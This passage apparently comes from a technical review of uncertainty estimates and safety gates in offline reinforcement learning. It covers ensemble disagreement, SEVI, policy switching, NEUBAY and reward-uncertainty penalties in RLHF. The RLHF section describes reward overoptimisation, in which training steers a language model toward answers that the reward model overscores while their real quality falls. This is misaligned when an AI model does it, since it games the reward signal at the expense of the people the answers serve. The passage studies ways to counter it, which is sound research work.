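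Khan and Šiljak (2026) found a much weaker relationship between disagreement and error in *Nothing to Disagree About*, which used a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Their three networks predict the features of the next camera image, and a separate model converts these features into the block's position. One step ahead, the networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the predicted position. Over the longer predicted sequences that a planner relies on, the correlation fell to nearly zero.

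They then changed the environment partway through 200 test runs and measured how much each quantity changed compared with an otherwise identical run:

| Change | Error in the physical prediction | Gap between predicted and observed image features | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove, first step | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

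Disagreement decreased on the slippery floor even though the predictions got much worse. A detector based on disagreement flagged only 2% of those runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak attribute the failure to the networks' inputs, which include the block's position but not how it responded to the last push. All the networks therefore miss the change in friction, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't help. The gap between the predicted and observed images does reflect the change, but only after the robot has acted. Khan and Šiljak also gave their networks far less training than the published model had, although they checked the results most likely to depend on training against that model.

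The evidential network in SEVI did better at a different task, detecting whether a robot's run would become unsafe. Shithil and Liu compared it with an ensemble of five networks on removing a block from a stack, placing a nut on a peg, and inserting a USB connector. The unfamiliar conditions included new camera angles, moved objects and rearranged cables.

| Task and conditions | Unsafe runs detected, ensemble | Unsafe runs detected, SEVI | Safe runs passed, ensemble | Safe runs passed, SEVI |
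|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, familiar | 86% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Block, unfamiliar | 63% | 73% | 85% | 88% |
| Nut, familiar | 39% | 66% | 89% | 83% |
| Nut, unfamiliar | 34% | 48% | 85% | 83% |
| USB, familiar | 82% | 82% | 75% | 86% |
| USB, unfamiliar | 43% | 57% | 85% | 91% |

Both methods missed more unsafe runs in unfamiliar conditions, where a gate matters most. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 USB runs in unfamiliar conditions would become unsafe. At SEVI's rates, the detector would catch about 28 of them and raise about 86 false alarms. Stopping the same number of runs at random would catch only about six. The detector is therefore useful, but three quarters of its alarms would be false.

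Another test supports the claim that the evidential score reflects missing data. Shithil and Liu trained the network on 20, 100 or 200 recorded failures from one part of the USB task and tested it on 50 others from the same part. The uncertainty fell consistently as the number of recordings grew, as an elliptical norm would, but the test covers only one kind of failure.

### Switching to imitation when critics disagree

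Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement to choose between two policies after training. One is an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy with an ensemble of ten critics, the networks that estimate the values of actions. The other imitates the recorded behaviour. At every step, the agent works as follows:

1. Each policy proposes an action.
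2. The critics estimate the value of both actions, and the agent takes the median estimate for each.
3. The agent subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from the value of the reinforcement-learning action.
4. It takes that action if the reduced value is at least as high as the value of the imitation action. Otherwise, it imitates.

Suppose the medians are 90 for the reinforcement-learning action and 80 for the imitation action, and the critics' standard deviation for the reinforcement-learning action is 8. With a multiplier of 1, the agent compares 90 − 8 = 82 with 80 and takes the reinforcement-learning action. With a multiplier of 2, it compares 90 − 16 = 74 with 80 and imitates. Neggatu and colleagues use a larger multiplier when the recorded episodes all earned similar returns, which they take as a sign that the data are narrow. With this gate, unlike an elliptical one,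 a large enough estimated gain can outweigh the uncertainty.

The table shows scores on the D4RL benchmark. In the maze task, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Dataset | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 51.5 | 100.7 | 101.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
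| Walker2d, expert data | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, expert data | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 0 | 2.7 | 71.0 |

Averaged over all 12 robot-movement datasets, imitation scored 65.2, reinforcement learning 74.7 and switching 87.2. A method that keeps the policy close to the data during training did better, at 96.4. In the maze, two policies that almost always failed on their own succeeded 71% of the time when combined.

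On the expert Hopper dataset, the gated agent scored below the 110.6 it would have reached by imitating at every step, so it must often have trusted the reinforcement-learning policy when it shouldn't have. Neggatu and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, which made the critics overconfident and led them to agree on wrong values outside the data. A higher average score therefore doesn't establish that the agent switches at the right times.

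They don't state how often the agent falls back on imitation. A graph of later online training shows the agent imitating less often as new data reduce the critics' disagreement. In the maze tasks, the agent still imitated some of the time even after it was performing almost perfectly.

### Replacing a robot's unsafe actions

SEVI uses its evidential network to gate a robot's actions while the robot learns. If the predicted risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot to a safer position. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy offline on 150 to 200 human demonstrations per task. The main policy keeps learning from new experience, so the system is only partly offline.

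They set the two thresholds for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered the final success rate by less than 9% on every task. To test whether uncertainty adds anything to predicted risk, they also ran the same system with a gate that ignores it:

| Task | Success, risk only | Success, risk and uncertainty | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk and uncertainty |
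|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 77% | 81% | 234 | 154 |
| Nut | 63% | 67% | 360 | 310 |
| USB | 66% | 83% | 32 | 15 |

The USB figures are averages over three training sessions of three hours each on a real robot. Both versions use the same recovery policy, so the difference comes from when it takes over. This is better evidence about the gate than comparing two entirely different methods would be. But a gate with two reasons to intervene may intervene more often, and using the recovery policy more might prevent accidents regardless of what triggers it.

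The intervention rate would help to settle this, but Shithil and Liu show it only as a curve from one USB session, where it falls as the main policy improves. Comparing against random interventions at the same rate would be more informative. Goel and colleagues did this for SeqRejectron, but neither SEVI nor the switching method has a comparable published test.

### Elliptical scores for reward models

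The last-layer elliptical norm can be tested on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to get high scores. The reward model can score some unusual answers too highly, and training then steers the language model towards them. This is the same problem as with treatment C. The score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

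In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) compute the elliptical norm of an answer from the reward model's last layer, with a data matrix built from all the answers people compared. They prove that the error in the reward is at most a multiple of this norm plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The constant is the same for every answer, so even an answer with a tiny norm can have an error as large as the constant.

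To measure real errors, the experiments used a larger reward model in place of the human judges. As the language model trained, the elliptical score generally rose with the gap between the two reward models' outputs. It tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models did, especially on a summarisation task. The paper plots this relationship but gives no correlation coefficient.

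Their training method finds the reward weights within the plausible ellipsoid that give the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference answers. As in the actor-critic method of Zanette and colleagues, the penalty therefore depends on the norm of an average feature vector. It isn't applied to each answer separately, so uncertainties that cancel across answers add nothing to it. On the summarisation task, people and GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to those from standard training in 75% of comparisons and rated them worse in 18%. Much of this advantage came from the reference answers, since the figures were 55% and 39% when standard training used them too.

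How large should the penalty be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive its size from a setting that already exists. Standard training subtracts k times the KL divergence between the new language model and the original one, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary that may replace the believed distribution p of an answer's reward r with a worse distribution Q, but also pays k times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary minimises

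(the average reward under Q) + k · KL(Q‖p)

The best choice gives low rewards more weight, in proportion to e^(−r/k). Substituting it back gives the reward that training should use:

−k · log(the average of e^(−r/k) under p)

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2k). Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the penalty, whereas the penalty β·u in linear problems would only double. For large k, the formula approaches the average reward, and for small k it approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble.

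The normal approximation can score an answer too low. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and the other two give it 0. With k = 1, the exact formula gives about 0.70 and the approximation 0.71. With k = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

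The derivation doesn't fully remove the need to choose a penalty. Hahami and colleagues use the same k for the adversary and the language model for simplicity, but say the two could differ. The uncertainty estimates must also be accurate, and the paper has no experiments that test this. A second derivation, which averages over the uncertainty instead of imagining an adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2k), so whether uncertainty should lower or raise an answer's reward depends on the goal.

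### Doing without a penalty

Trying an uncertain action can be worthwhile if the agent can learn from the result. Suppose treatment E cures either everyone or no one, with equal probability, while treatment A always earns 0.5. With 100 patients arriving one at a time, a pessimistic agent gives everyone A and earns 50. Another agent gives E to the first patient and then gives the rest whichever treatment is better. It earns 100 if E works and 49.5 if it doesn't, or about 75 on average. However, the first patient may receive a useless treatment.

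Ni and colleagues' algorithm NEUBAY uses this idea. It trains 100 models of the environment and treats each as possibly correct. The agent trains in one randomly chosen model at a time and uses the history of the episode so far, so it can learn to infer which model fits. It maximises the average return across the models, with no penalty for uncertainty.

NEUBAY still has a gate, which ends an imagined episode when disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset. After such a cutoff, MOReL assigns the worst possible reward, but NEUBAY uses the critic's estimate of the remaining return, which may be too high. Longer episodes give that estimate less weight. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256.

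A stricter cutoff made the agent more vulnerable to overestimation. When Ni and colleagues set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because shorter episodes relied more on inflated estimates.

The table compares NEUBAY with the best competing method on each benchmark. For the last two benchmarks, the comparison includes only methods that also learn a model of the environment.

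| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, robot movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, robot movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score to date on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. It raised the best score from 27.9 to 34.1 on random data for the Walker2d robot and from 74.1 to 91.3 on a pen-turning task. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

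Adding a penalty to the same algorithm gives a fairer test of pessimism. On the 12 D4RL datasets, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged, at 79.8 or 80.4 depending on the penalty's size, and a large penalty reduced it to 57.4. But the right penalty raised the score on medium-quality Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8. Penalties help on some datasets and hurt on others. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policy in the real environment, as benchmark studies usually do.

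Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent will continue to adapt after training, offline training should preserve its ability to remember, explore and correct mistakes. An action that offline training has all but ruled out may be hard to recover later, even if it is good. A gate has this problem when it never gets data on the actions it refuses.

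The paper reports no new benchmark results and relies on NEUBAY for its main evidence. It accepts that some conservatism may still be necessary and that conservative methods suit high-stakes settings. In a hospital, the argument is strongest for treatments whose effects appear quickly and can be reversed. If a drug can cause permanent harm, the agent may learn this only after a patient has been harmed.

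### Good behaviour with the wrong rewards

An agent can also score well without learning much about rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in benchmark datasets with zeros or with the negatives of the true rewards. On many datasets, offline agents still learned to perform well. The researchers attribute this to pessimism, which encourages agents to stay near the data, and to how people collected the data, which meant that staying near them often led to good behaviour.

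This can happen with the hospital's three treatments. If every recorded reward is zero, the penalties alone give lower estimates of −0.05 for A, −0.17 for B and −1.55 for C. The agent chooses A, the best treatment, because doctors used it most. If the hospital instead records each reward r as 1 − r, the lower estimates are 0.45 for A, 0.58 for B and −1.55 for C. The agent still avoids C but now chooses B, which earns half as much as A.

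This robustness is useful when rewards contain mistakes, but it makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. An agent can earn a high return by staying close to good data even if its value estimates are meaningless. To find out whether a gate refuses the right actions, researchers have to compare the outcomes with and without each refusal, which usually requires a simulator.
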